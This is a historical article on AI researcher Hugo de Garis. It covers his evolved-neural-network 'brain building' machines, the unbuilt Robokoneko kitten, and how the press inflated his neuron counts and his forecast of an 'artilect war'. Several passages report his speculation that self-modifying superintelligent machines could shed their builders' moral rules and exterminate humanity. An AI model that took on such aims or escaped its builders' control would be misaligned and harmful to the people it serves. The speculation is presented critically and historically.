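# Press portrayals of Hugo de Garis as the "brain builder" in the 1990s and 2000s

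## Who Hugo de Garis was, what he was building and what he predicted

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian artificial intelligence researcher. He spent most of the 1990s at a laboratory in Japan, working on what he called an artificial brain. He also predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would become possible in the 21st century, and that a war over whether to build them would kill billions. Newspapers, magazines, websites and television programmes covered both the machine and the prediction, often calling him the "brain builder", a title he had given himself.

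### Career

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia and left for England in his early twenties, after the government conscripted him for the Vietnam War and he failed the medical. He tutored mathematics in Cambridge, worked with computers for companies in Brussels, got bored, and at 40 went back to university there for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. These details are de Garis's own account, from *The Artilect War* (2001), the draft of a book he published in 2005. A seminar notice from the Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, dates the doctorate to 1991, but other accounts give 1992.

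He moved to Japan in 1992 and a year later joined ATR, the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International, near Kyoto, where he headed the Brain Builder Group. The group may have been smaller than its name suggests. De Garis complained that his manager allowed only one person per project and that he didn't get an assistant until 1996, who left after a year. But in *Building Artificial Brains* (1999), a student paper from Indiana University, McLennan wrote that around 100 other researchers worldwide had some part in the work, so much of the help presumably came from a distance.

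In 2000 he took the project to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt the next year. *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (KurzweilAI, 2001) gives 10 September 2001 as the start date of his associate professorship there. He stayed until 2006, then went to Wuhan University in China and later to Xiamen University, where he ran an artificial brain laboratory until he retired in 2010.

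### How the machine was supposed to work

The idea grew out of his small-scale doctoral work. An artificial neuron adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total passes a threshold. De Garis connected 16 of them to each other and to themselves, which gave him 256 weights to set. Each weight took 8 bits, so a string of 2,048 ones and zeros described the whole network. To find a good string he used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. He would generate, say, 100 random strings, build the network that each described, let it drive a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measure how far the legs moved. He threw out the strings that did poorly, copied the others with a few random changes, and repeated the test for hundreds of rounds until the legs walked.

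A library of networks could produce many behaviours if each network produced one. De Garis went on to simulate a four-legged creature called Lizzy, with one network for walking and another for turning, and added networks that detected signals and networks that chose between behaviours. He called each network a module and reasoned that a large enough collection of them deserved the name "artificial brain". The Krasnow Institute's notice gives a more developed definition: tens of thousands of evolved modules, assembled into an architecture that humans have specified. An assembly that meets this definition need not think, or resemble an animal's brain except in the general style of its parts.

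Lizzy already slowed noticeably with a dozen modules running. In the summer of 1992, an engineer at George Mason University told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring the user can set and reset as often as he likes by loading a string of bits. The genetic algorithm bred strings of bits, so de Garis could briefly turn each candidate into a real circuit and test it at the speed of electronics.

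He still needed a neural network simple enough to fit on a chip. He chose a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at each tick of a clock, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. His first three-dimensional version used about 60,000 rules, too many for a chip. In 1996 his assistant, a German student named Felix Gers, devised a much simpler version, and Michael Korkin of the Colorado firm Genobyte built a computer around it from 72 reprogrammable chips. This was the CAM-Brain Machine, or CBM ("CAM" stands for cellular automata machine).

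One module will do as an example. Certain cells in the visual region of a cat's brain fire when a line at a particular angle moves across the animal's view, a discovery that won David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel a Nobel prize. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, described how they evolved an artificial counterpart:

1. **Growth.** The module starts as a cube of cells, 24 to a side in the standard size, blank except for scattered neurons. A "chromosome" of about 91,000 bits gives every cell its growth instructions. Branches spread from the neurons through the blank cells, axons to carry signals out and dendrites to carry them in, until they have filled the available space. Where an axon runs into a dendrite, signals can cross.
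2. **Testing.** The researchers feed the circuit a 12-by-12 grid of inputs. In one trial the top row fires, then the row below it, and so on down, which imitates a line sweeping across the eye. In the other trial 12 inputs fire at random at each tick.
3. **Scoring and selection.** The more pulses the circuit gives out for the moving line than for the random flicker, the higher its score. The best circuits survive, the rest of the next generation comes from altered copies, and the cycle repeats.

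After several hundred generations, the best circuit gave 35 more pulses for the line than for the noise. The team ran this test as a software simulation before the CBM was ready. They admitted that they had no idea how the circuit did it, and regarded this as a drawback of a method that made for better engineering but worse science.

The CBM was built to make such runs quick. A full-length run meant growing and testing up to 60,000 circuits, which took as long as 69 minutes on an older special-purpose computer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At that rate, ten thousand modules would have taken about 500 days nonstop. The team advertised the CBM as needing "about a second" per module. Their own figures (829 billion cell updates for a full run, at up to 152 billion a second) come to five or six seconds, still far less than 69 minutes, and de Garis wrote "a few seconds" in his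 book draft.

Each finished module was then stored in memory. The modules were evolved, but a human "brain architect" had to decide which ones the brain should contain and list the connections between their individual outputs and inputs. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) gives the example of output 2 of module 3102 going to input 134 of module 63195. To run the assembled brain, the machine would load one module into its chips, pass signals through it, save the output pulses and load the next module, cycling through all of them fast enough to steer a robot. The brain would therefore have been a very large file processed by one small circuit, rather than one huge circuit.

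This left the hardest part to people. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for an engineer to think up each module's function and its test, so 64,000 modules would take a team of 16 two years. People also had to work out how to combine thousands of modules into something that behaved like a kitten, which the genetic algorithm did not address. De Garis and colleagues called this the project's greatest research challenge, and they never got as far as solving it.

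The kitten was Robokoneko, a planned robot about 25 centimetres long with 23 motors, a camera and microphones. The ATR report states openly that the team wanted something that "would attract a lot of media attention", partly because a robot's behaviour would persuade people without doctorates that a brain was controlling it, and partly because the team expected the attention to bring funding after 2001.

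### The argument for an artilect war

De Garis called a machine vastly more intelligent than any human an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". According to World Wide Words, a site about English usage, he apparently coined the term. His forecast links several claims that vary widely in strength.

His argument begins with computing power. Chip makers had been doubling the density of their circuits every year or two, and he expected them to continue until about 2020, when a single atom would hold one bit. An object the size of an apple has about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. In *The Artilect War*, a short conference paper from his years in China that shares the book's title, de Garis estimated that such an object could process 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second. He put the human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>4</sup> connections each and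 10 bits a second per connection. The ratio between the two, which compares only raw switching speed, is 10<sup>24</sup>, and this is the source of the "trillions of trillions" that recurs in his interviews.

He knew that speed is not intelligence, and said so. His bridge from one to the other was neuroscience. Molecule-sized instruments would show how the brain's circuits work, engineers would copy them, and since nature had already produced intelligent beings out of ordinary matter, it could be done. He expected this to take decades. He thought a sudden runaway, in which machines redesign themselves beyond human reach within a short time, unlikely for the next 50 years or so. That view matters more to the forecast than it might seem to, because in the book's glossary he concedes that if machines climbed from the first signs of intelligence to runaway growth in less than about five years,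 people would not have time to form camps and there would be no artilect war at all. (There might still be a war between humans and machines, which he expected humans to lose.)

De Garis also claimed that nobody could guarantee the artilects' goodwill. His favourite comparison was with a person swatting a mosquito. He had made a better argument earlier, about machines that improve themselves by experimenting randomly on their own structure. He argued that a later version might lose whatever moral rules the builders had put in, and that humans would not be intelligent enough to see this coming, so the only way to reduce the risk to zero was not to build them.

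He thought humanity would divide over whether to build artilects. Cosmists would want to build them, seeing this as the next step in evolution and something close to a religion. Terrans would want to forbid it, and if the Cosmists persisted, would kill a few million of them to save billions of people. The Cosmists would see the attack coming and arm themselves. He dismissed the compromise in which people turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their brains, because he thought Terrans would hate these "Cyborgs" just as much. He expected the split to be bitter because it would be close, and as evidence he cited votes taken at his lectures, which came out somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60. But people who attend a lecture on artilects are an unrepresentative sample, and a show of hands commits them to nothing. De Garis himself wrote in the same draft that most people would probably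 side with the Terrans when they actually had to choose. If so, a ban looks at least as likely as a war between equals.

De Garis used "gigadeath" to mean deaths in the billions, a figure he reached by extending a line on a graph. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) starts from about 200 million political deaths in the 20th century, from wars, purges and genocides, and extrapolates to the weapons of the late 21st. A single total can't establish a trend, but the conference paper includes the graph, which shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. That is a 50- to 100-fold rise in the 130 years to 1945, and the same rise again would mean 2.5 to 10 billion dead in a war around 2075. The extrapolation rests on three points and leaves out the half-century after 1945, in which no war came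 near the Second World War's toll.

The graph also has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. De Garis called gigadeath the characteristic toll of *any* major war late in the century, so the figure is his estimate of how deadly such a war would be and gives no reason to expect one. In his scenario, people do the killing, in an "artilect war" between two human factions over machines that may not exist yet. A story about killer robots can easily miss this.

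### The warning came first

De Garis raised the prospect of an AI apocalypse before he had a machine to promote, so he probably didn't add it for effect. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, De Garis (1989) already used the word "artilect", asked who or what would be the dominant species, and called for a world conference on the question. The article appeared in *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 2, dated 15 June 1989, when he was still a doctoral student working with networks of 16 neurons. He first heard of a reprogrammable chip three years later and joined ATR a year after that.

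A companion essay, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990), appeared in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. His web page marked it "written May 1989". The copy there carries his ATR address, which he must have added later, and cites the June article, so he either knew that article was coming or revised the essay after May. The essay can safely be dated to 1989 to 1990. In it, he foresees a conflict between the Cosmists and their opponents, the "Terras", on "a planetary and military scale". He gives no death toll for that conflict and mentions billions of dead only in a comparison with nuclear war. He also suggests a possible way out, in which the Cosmists leave for a distant planet and take the risk there, though he doubted that the Terras would accept it. By 2001 the structure of his argument was much the same, but he wrote that he could see no way out.

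In the 1980s de Garis had campaigned in the European media as a "masculist", against women who lived on their husbands' earnings, and he counted more than 150 appearances in half a dozen countries. He wrote that this had taught him how to push a new ideology to the media, and he linked it directly to his current work for Cosmism. He also wanted the book to reach journalists first and, through them, the public. The book was slow to get into print. An American literary agent found an early draft well written but "fantastical", and the philosopher Peter Singer told de Garis that he could not decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

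De Garis says he took neither side for about ten years, then declared himself a Cosmist after friends accused him of hypocrisy. His texts from 2001 are less settled. In the February essay he says "I'm both", then adds that never seeing the artilects born would be a worse tragedy than the extinction of humanity. In the book draft he is "publicly" a Terran, because he is raising the alarm, and "privately" a Cosmist. He did not think his warnings obliged him to stop work. He argued that near-human intelligence was decades off, that robots would do a great deal of good in the meantime, and that humanity could make its decision when the machines started to become really smart.

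## What the press reported about the artificial brain, and what was built

*Wired* headlined its December 1997 profile of de Garis "The Brain Builder", but he had been using the title for years. *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, an undated early notice by de Garis that cites a 1994 paper, ends with the address of his "Brain Builder Group". In a 1996 conference paper, *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he predicted that "brain building" would become a research specialty with its own conferences and journals, and later an industry. The headline made an ambition sound like an existing occupation. De Garis was more modest when Jon Bashor interviewed him for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In the resulting article, *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999), he said that few people worked on brain building and that his own lab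 was "a bit fringey".

### Why the kitten suited reporters

The robot kitten was easier to photograph than a file of neural networks. De Garis told a reporter for The Independent's *Meet Robokitty*, in late 1999, that the robot was purely a means of showing off the brain. De Garis and Korkin wrote that they had chosen it "to silence our critics", who found a billion neurons ludicrous at a time when most neural networks had tens or hundreds. His test of success was also easy to follow without technical knowledge. He told Bashor that he would be satisfied if the kitten amused an average person for half an hour. The CBM's cabinet was also designed to be looked at. It had a curved outer layer to suggest a slice of cortex, with a grey section for the circuit boards and a white one for the power supply, after the brain's grey and white matter.

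The timing was also good, because Sony had just put the Aibo, a robot dog, on sale, and the Tokyo allocation had sold out in 20 minutes. The Independent opened with a Japanese family and their Aibo, then described de Garis's kitten as being as far above the Aibo as a mammal is above an insect. But the kitten existed only in drawings and animations, while the Aibo was already walking around the family's apartment, though it sometimes walked into the walls.

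### The promises by date

- **November 1996: a billion neurons by 2001.** De Garis wrote on his web page that his group already had 10 million neurons and expected to finish on time. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, in *de Garis brain project* (1996), copied the passage to a mailing list. Thirteen months later he looked again, and in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (1997) he quoted the same number and the same date.
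- **1997: a kitten with 10,000 modules.** In the abstract of a talk, de Garis's *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he planned to evolve the modules in 1998 and put them into the kitten. In December, *Wired* gave the kitten two years.
- **January 1999: nearly 40 million neurons.** *New Scientist* and the BBC both printed this figure. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), which reused *New Scientist*'s text, called the machine a "neuronal Frankenstein". Bashor gave the same number and expected the kitten within a couple of years.
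- **December 1999: 75 million neurons.** De Garis gave this figure in a column of his own, *Cutting edge* in Times Higher Education (1999), and mentioned plans for a second machine that could handle a billion.
- **January 2000: 75 million, then 10 billion, then 1,000 billion.** The Melbourne newspaper *The Age* (2000) reported that de Garis would finish the first brain in 2001, the second in about 2007 and the third in about 2011.

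The target for 2001 had fallen by more than nine-tenths in three years. De Garis openly acknowledged this in 1999, calling the billion the project's "original aim" both on his web page and in an abstract for the Krasnow Institute. On the web page he added that the real number would be 75 million at most. In September 1999 a reader of the technology site Slashdot, lostkluster, in *CAM-Brain*, still announced a project that would have "billions of artificial neurons by year 2001", and another reader pasted de Garis's correction underneath. McLennan reported the cut, to 40 million, but still judged the group "not far behind" schedule, although 40 million is 4% of a billion. *The Age* omitted the old target and reported only rising numbers.

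The expected date for the robot kitten also kept moving back. The kitten was described as two years away in December 1997, a couple of years away in January 1999, and "about 2 years" away in an article de Garis and Korkin wrote in 2000.

### What the neuron counts measured

All of these totals come from multiplying the number of modules by the number of neurons in each. In 1997 a module had roughly 100 neurons, so the 10,000-module kitten would have had a million. In the same abstract, de Garis promised a billion for 2001, which was already unrealistic by his own figures. A billion neurons would have taken 10 million modules, and his plan for that many was for a Japanese national project that he hoped would employ 2,000 engineers from 2000 to 2005.

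The CBM's modules were bigger, each a cube of 13,824 cells with room for at most 1,152 neurons, one for every 12 cells. The specifications that McLennan copied out list 32,768 modules, which gives a maximum of 37,748,736 neurons, the "nearly 40 million" of the news stories. With 64,000 modules the maximum is about 74 million, close to the advertised 75 million. The jump between the two figures in 1999 therefore came from doubling the number of modules the machine could store.

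These figures are the number of neurons the memory could hold if somebody evolved every module and filled every position. De Garis had counted this way from early on. The 50,000 neurons in his early notice were roughly the number he could grow in the machine on his desk.

Filling the CBM's memory would still have shown little about how clever the kitten was. A neuron in the CBM is a single cell with a counter. Each incoming pulse adds or subtracts one, and the cell fires when the total passes a threshold, usually 2. De Garis estimated that a neuron in a human brain has 10,000 connections. McLennan pointed out that the CBM's modules could not learn once they had evolved. A module's thousand or so neurons usually fed a single output that carried one bit at a time. De Garis and Korkin published an example in which the best evolved module followed a target curve fairly well for a while and then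 diverged from it. Longer behaviours would need several modules running in turn. What thousands of modules could do together depended on the connections between them, which nobody had yet designed.

*The Age* accepted the neuron counts uncritically. It described the 75 million neurons as similar in capability to those in a human brain, which they weren't, and called the kitten's brain an "artilect". It put the 10-billion-neuron machine at "about the level of a village idiot", on the grounds that the human cortex has 23 billion neurons in a man and 19 billion in a woman. (The phrase has no quotation marks in the story, so it may be the reporter's and not de Garis's.) If intelligence were proportional to neuron count, the average woman would be about a sixth less intelligent than the average man, which is false. The newspaper also mentioned a future brain "40 times smarter" than a man. Since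 1,000 billion divided by 23 billion is about 43, this figure was probably also a ratio of neuron counts.

The prediction of a village idiot by 2007 is hard to reconcile with what de Garis told Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later worked with him in China. In Goertzel's profile, *Hugo de Garis*, written during the Starlab years, de Garis said that "real AI" was still many decades away and that "we still haven't a clue how the brain works".

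### Who was asked for a second opinion

*New Scientist* quoted a doubt about the machine from Igor Aleksander, a neural network researcher at Imperial College London. Many other reporters quoted no outside critic of it. Bashor relied on de Garis alone. *The Independent* interviewed other robotics researchers, but only about the Aibo and Japanese attitudes to machines, and was itself sceptical only about the artilect war. *The Age* cited one other expert, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and presented him as agreeing with de Garis.

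Several critics posted in the Slashdot discussion. One, who said he had worked on Carnegie Mellon University's robot football team, objected that the project had evolved only simple motions in a simulator. He wrote that Rodney Brooks's group had done as much on a real robot several years earlier, and that Sony had needed about two years to turn a working simulation of a four-legged robot into a working robot. Another critic had belonged to the MIT group whose computer de Garis used before the CBM. He reported that an undergraduate who had worked in both groups thought de Garis's ideas were "kinda flaky" and didn't work very well. A third expected the breakthrough to come when somebody worked out the brain's architecture, regardless of how many neurons the hardware could hold.

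These comments were pseudonymous, and the first critic guessed wrongly about the kind of network. But McLennan, who was sympathetic to the project, supports the critic's main point. By March 1999 the group had evolved motions such as "walk", "bow" and "breast stroke", but only for a simplified model of the kitten made of blocks. The team could not use a real robot, because evolving one module took about 60,000 trials and a human judge could not have seen the tiny improvements from one generation to the next. Software could simulate the complete kitten, but it ran on an ordinary PC and was too slow. So the team used the block model and wrote approximate starting values by hand. The famous one-second evolution could do little for the kitten's movements, which were the part the public would see.

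The machine still made the record books. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short press report, says that the 2001 *Guinness Book of World Records* named it the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain" and credits it with 74.5 million neurons. That figure is again the number the memory could hold. The reporter saw the machine in a basement office in Boulder, where Korkin was also present. Goertzel's profile gives the title as "World's Largest Artificial Brain". lostkluster's post of September 1999, written before the group had begun research with the machine, gives the planned title as "Most Powerful".

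### What became of the machines

Genobyte finished the CBM in 1999, though de Garis had expected it by the end of 1997. De Garis and Korkin date its first research use to December 1999, two months before de Garis left ATR. Genobyte built four of the machines in all, but they did not lead to a working kitten brain.

ATR closed the laboratory in February 2001, as it had long planned, so the closure is not evidence of how ATR judged the project. Masanobu Higashida's director's message, *Schanze Toward the Next Stage of ATR*, describes the closure as scheduled, and as early as 1996 de Garis had called CAM-Brain an eight-year project ending in 2001. Starlab's bankruptcy in June 2001, by contrast, was unplanned.

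De Garis gave his explanation in the summer of 2002, and Broderick reposted it as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002). Starlab had bought a CBM for half a million dollars and received it in the summer of 2000. The building had poor air conditioning, and the power often failed when someone turned the machine on, so the chief executive seems to have decided that the machine didn't work. It worked after Starlab moved to a larger building, but de Garis thought the chief executive had stopped reading his emails by then. Starlab had not paid the full price. De Garis's hardware colleague, whom he doesn't name, had internet access to the machine for updates. After a threatening email to the chief executive, the colleague used that access to switch the machine off. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not want to confront anyone. He left for his summer conferences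 expecting a loan to settle the bill, but the laboratory went bankrupt. He had seen the machine running for about a month. He supposed that the three machines in Japan and Europe were sitting unused, and that his former colleague might be playing with the fourth, in the United States.

This is de Garis's side of a three-way quarrel, and he admits to being bitter about the other two parties. His figure of one month of running time is probably reliable, since it does him no credit. But his account explains only why one machine stopped. ATR had another from December 1999, and its laboratory stayed open for 14 more months. Even with every bill paid, de Garis would have needed two years and a team of engineers to design the modules, and then a way of joining them up. More machines would also have been hard to get, because the manufacturer had stopped making the chip that the CBM depended on. Some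 research did continue after the project ended. In *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout (2003) were still working on networks for the CBM, but they designed them by hand, which evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

### New brains in Utah and China

In August 2001, two months after Starlab's bankruptcy, KurzweilAI announced de Garis's move to Utah State University. He now promised a new brain-building machine and a brain to go with it every five years. The announcement included the Starlab project's goal of 75 million neurons but left out what had happened to the project.

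By the following summer his group had turned to quantum algorithms, which he said would test every possible chromosome at once and make evolution redundant. This was too hopeful, because a quantum computer can process all the candidates together but a measurement returns only one of them. The best general search method still takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates, which for a CBM chromosome of 91,000 bits is roughly 2<sup>45,500</sup>.

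The university's student newspaper covered the project in Seth Jeppesen's undated *Professor to build mechanical brain*. The planned machine was now described as having all the cognitive and creative capacity of a human brain and running a million times faster. Jeppesen reported that de Garis had no machine to work with, having acquired one in 1996 and used it until it was lost in the "Dot Com Crash". By de Garis's own account, Starlab bought its machine in 2000 and he saw it run for a month. The article presents the loss as bad luck, does not mention the billion-neuron brain due in 2001, and quotes no one but de Garis. A 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* states more bluntly that no intelligent system appears to have come out of the ATR machine, and that he failed to deliver a working brain at Starlab.

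In 2008 de Garis received a four-year grant of 3 million yuan to build "China's first artificial brain". By October the budget was 10.5 million yuan. In *The China-Brain Project*, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues describe a team of 20 at Xiamen University that planned to evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 modules by the end of 2011. They had given up on evolving movement, and instead used a commercial two-legged robot, the NAO, whose 25 motors were controlled by the manufacturer's software. They still reasoned about publicity as before. Since nobody would see the brain itself, they hoped that the robot's behaviour would impress people, "at least enough for the funding of the research project to be continued".

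They had some results after six months. They photographed six people from five angles each and evolved a network on some of the pictures of one person, and it recognised the rest of that person's pictures. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. But they had not yet written the software to connect the modules. The first "micro-brain" was to have about a dozen modules, roughly the number at which Lizzy had become too slow in the early 1990s.

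In their paper, de Garis and colleagues do not mention the earlier attempt, the CBM. They write that de Garis had previously "always used fully connected neural networks", which is true of the walking stick legs but not of the CBM, whose neurons connected only where their branches met. dw2blog's *the china brain project and the future of industry* (2009), written during a conference in Virginia, quoted the paper's figures for the project's budget and staffing and suggested that de Garis's talk might be among the most significant there. De Garis retired late in 2010, a year before the project was due to end.

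## How the press presented a builder who warned against his own work

In August 1997 Kristi Coale interviewed de Garis for Wired News, *Wired* magazine's sister news site, under the headline "The Architect of Man's Demise". In December the magazine ran its own interview and called him "The Brain Builder". The machine was still unfinished when each article appeared. Between them, the two articles contain most of the story that other reporters would tell for the next decade, about a scientist who fears what he is building, says so, and continues. They include a comparison with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, pressed the United States to start work on the bomb and later campaigned against dropping it on Japan. They also include the obvious question, "why are you doing this?", and a Cosmist's answer, that humanity ought to build something greater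 than itself.

The comparison with Szilard is a little generous to de Garis. Szilard had a mechanism in mind, one neutron releasing others, and tried to keep it secret, whereas de Garis had no mechanism for intelligence and wanted as much publicity as he could get. De Garis was still using the bomb comparison years later in Utah. He told Jeppesen, the student reporter, that most people in the 1930s had thought a city-destroying bomb was science fiction, while nuclear physicists saw that it was possible. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a forecast only because it sounds absurd, but it gives no reason to believe de Garis's forecast, since most forecasts that sound absurd turn out to be wrong.

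On the first page of his 2001 book draft, de Garis anticipates readers asking why he doesn't "just stop it and do something else", and answers that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe. Some pages later he gives another reason, less appealing to the press, that dangerous machines are decades away and current research does no harm. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, a telephone interview from his years in China, the interviewer asked, "But aren't you making an artificial brain?" De Garis said yes, and that it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at its present "puny" level. Asked about "the flip side of the coin", he said that building artilects would put humanity at risk of extinction.

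If de Garis was right that the artilects he feared would not arrive in his lifetime, the machines he was building might at most prove to be distant precursors, after several breakthroughs by other people. This duller explanation would have spoiled the story of a builder who warned against his own work.

### From the kitten to the asteroid

De Garis expected decades of neuroscience to lead from the circuits of the 1990s to the artilects, but reporters tended to present the kitten as the link. The clearest case is an article in The Independent, which must date from about November 1999 because the Japanese family in it had owned their robot dog since August, "three short months". The reporter wrote that a kitten-sized brain would probably lead "fairly quickly" to a human-sized one and then to much bigger ones. A few paragraphs later, the article quoted a passage from de Garis's website about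 "asteroid-sized" artilects.

In his December 1999 column for Times Higher Education, de Garis took the same shortcut as the press, going in six sentences from a Robokitty that would be "very entertaining" to "godlike brains that one day may decide to exterminate us".

*The Age*, in the January 2000 story that Terry Colvin reposted to a mailing list, tied the danger even more closely to the laboratory. It opened with de Garis's fear that "his experiments" might end in the extermination of the human race, then gave the kitten's schedule. It also quoted him as expecting that by about 2011, when he hoped to finish his third brain, people would be debating whether to go any further. That was early for someone who thought real AI was many decades off, though the debate could start long before the machines were ready.

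In Utah, the project gave de Garis's warning authority even though there was no machine. Jeppesen's article probably dates from 2003 or 2004, since the machine had gone "a few years ago" and de Garis was still writing his book. Jeppesen reported that storing one bit on each atom, combined with the brain technology de Garis was developing, could make artilects possible.

*Christianity Today* covered the book when it was new and de Garis was still in Utah, so in 2005 or 2006. The magazine compared the plot to a summer blockbuster and conceded that it "may or may not be science fiction", but noted that the author was a professor who headed an "Artificial Brain Project". In doing so, it relied too much on his job title. Evolving a circuit that detects a moving line gives a person some authority on circuits, but little on how political movements form or why they turn violent. A historian or a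 political scientist could have helped with those parts, but *The Independent*, *The Age* and Jeppesen quoted none.

### The *New York Times Magazine*, Zurich and the Discovery Channel

De Garis reportedly told the *New York Times Magazine* that "humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution," adding that the machines were godlike and that creating them was human destiny. The quotation is available only second-hand. The 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* dates it to 1 August 1999 but gives no headline or author, so it is unclear what question he was answering or whether the magazine also printed his fears. The words are probably genuine, because he said much the same elsewhere.

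On its own, the quotation makes him sound like a zealot. About three months later, he told The Independent that he was "terrified" of being remembered as the father of gigadeath. He held both views and would express both in one conversation, so an editor with room for two or three sentences could portray him as either zealous or fearful.

On 22 March 2000, de Garis debated Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, in Zurich. De Garis's own website carried the headline "De Garis (Cosmist) Fires the First Shot in a Gigadeath Artilect War" about the debate. Wikipedia's editors later repeated the idea, writing that the war "might be said to have begun" in Zurich.

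The editors also quote an account in which de Garis says he asked Warwick, out of curiosity, whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist. Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver, because the answer reminded him of a biography of Lenin in which an intellectual quarrel among Russian revolutionaries ended in civil war. The editors objected that Warwick's research on merging people with machines made him a Cyborg, not a Terran. Under de Garis's own scheme, Terrans would have wanted Warwick dead too.

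By then de Garis was about to start, or had just started, three weeks of filming for the Discovery Channel, which he finished in mid-April. His announcement survives because Bryan Moss copied it into a mailing-list post, *Hugo de Garis*, on 22 June 2000. The crew filmed in Britain, Belgium and Spain for a piece that would last ten minutes, probably under the title "Brain Child". De Garis listed the locations with some relish:

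- a First World War cemetery at Ypres, where the German army had made its infamous first gas attack
- Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used an early electronic computer
- a CAM-Brain Machine at a Belgian speech-technology company
- an "utterly bleak" stretch of Spanish mountains

He expected several hundred million viewers and wondered whether they would find the message too fantastical or it would cause "a storm of interest".

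Moss came across the film at two in the morning. He first heard de Garis say that people often asked him if he was some sort of Frankenstein, and answer, "Yes, I think I am." Moss described the film as showing the bomb, human skulls, a ruined world, and de Garis looking serious next to his machine while he explained that AI had more destructive potential than nuclear weapons.

The film-makers presumably chose the skulls, but the rest is harder to blame on them. De Garis had been comparing artilects with atomic bombs for about ten years, reasoning that a bomb at least has no intelligence of its own. The Frankenstein label probably started with other people, since Bioprocess Online had used it for the machine in January 1999, but he accepted it on camera. He also said in the film that he was glad to be alive now because he would die peacefully in his bed, while his grandchildren would probably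 be destroyed. He was pleased with that line and reprinted it eight years later in his conference paper on the artilect war, under the heading "Quote and Publicity".

A viewer had seen a short piece between programmes on the Discovery Channel "for some while" and remembered it as being about a conflict with the AI. In *Re: DiscoveryCh - AI* (2001), the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg identified the man in it as de Garis.

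### Mad scientists and films about robots

Ben Goertzel subtitled his profile, *Hugo de Garis*, "Mad Scientist, Brain Builder, Visionary Pessimist". The profile is undated, but de Garis was 54 and still at Starlab, which puts it in the first half of 2001. Goertzel wrote that many people had told de Garis he looked like a mad scientist, and that de Garis didn't mind. A colleague had asked Goertzel whether de Garis was "truly insane or not", and Goertzel said he wasn't.

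Goertzel explained better than most what was odd about de Garis. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, also warned the public about technology while working in it. But Joy worked on distributed computing and Lanier on computer vision, which had little to do with the dangers they described. De Garis worked directly on brain building and said it might destroy the world. Goertzel admired his courage but did not believe his forecast. He expected any future world war to be about religion, money and national pride.

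Goertzel misreported part of de Garis's forecast. He wrote that the Terrans would be willing to kill billions to prevent artilects, but de Garis's Terrans mean to save billions by killing a few million. Goertzel's version makes them seem insane, whereas de Garis describes people making a terrible calculation.

The Utah State student newspaper covered the warning at least three times. Riggs's *Professor predicts bleak future of war and machines* reported on a lunchtime lecture given sometime between 2001 and 2006. When de Garis asked the 19 people present to vote, ten chose the Cosmists, seven chose the Terrans, and two abstained. He said, "Obviously, I'm Cosmist", which is hard to reconcile with the claim in his book draft that he was a Terran in public.

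Unlike most professional reporters, Riggs explained that de Garis based his figure of billions of deaths on a graph of deaths in past wars. Riggs gave the Napoleonic wars tens of thousands of deaths, whereas de Garis's own graph has a million, so the curve climbs at least ten times as far in Riggs's version. Riggs also reported an objection from the audience, which most professional reporters had not done. Daren Olson, a doctoral student, argued that people would absorb the technology into their own lives. De Garis replied that this would only increase the Terrans' contempt, and that a baby with a powerful enough chip in its head would no longer be human.

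In the 2005 or 2006 book review *Professor warns about war over the building of super computers*, Shinney listed a war with more than a billion dead and "the eventual destruction of all mankind" by its own creations, said it had the elements of great science fiction, and added, "It's not fiction." De Garis was nearly certain of the war, but he called extermination by artilects a risk that nobody could rule out. The entire quarrel between his two camps is about whether to run that risk. Shinney did notice, as other writers did not, that de Garis favoured building the machines but argued better against it.

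Shinney also mentioned *The Matrix*. Jeppesen mentioned both that film and *The Terminator*, and Wikipedia called the scenario "very similar" to *The Terminator*. Logan's local newspaper, the *Herald Journal*, headlined its article of 5 April 2006 "Man vs. Machine". These comparisons, though natural, misrepresent the war de Garis predicted, because in both films the machines are the enemy. De Garis told Vice that he rejected "the Terminator scenario". He thought people would become alarmed and turn on each other well before the machines were clever enough to fight.

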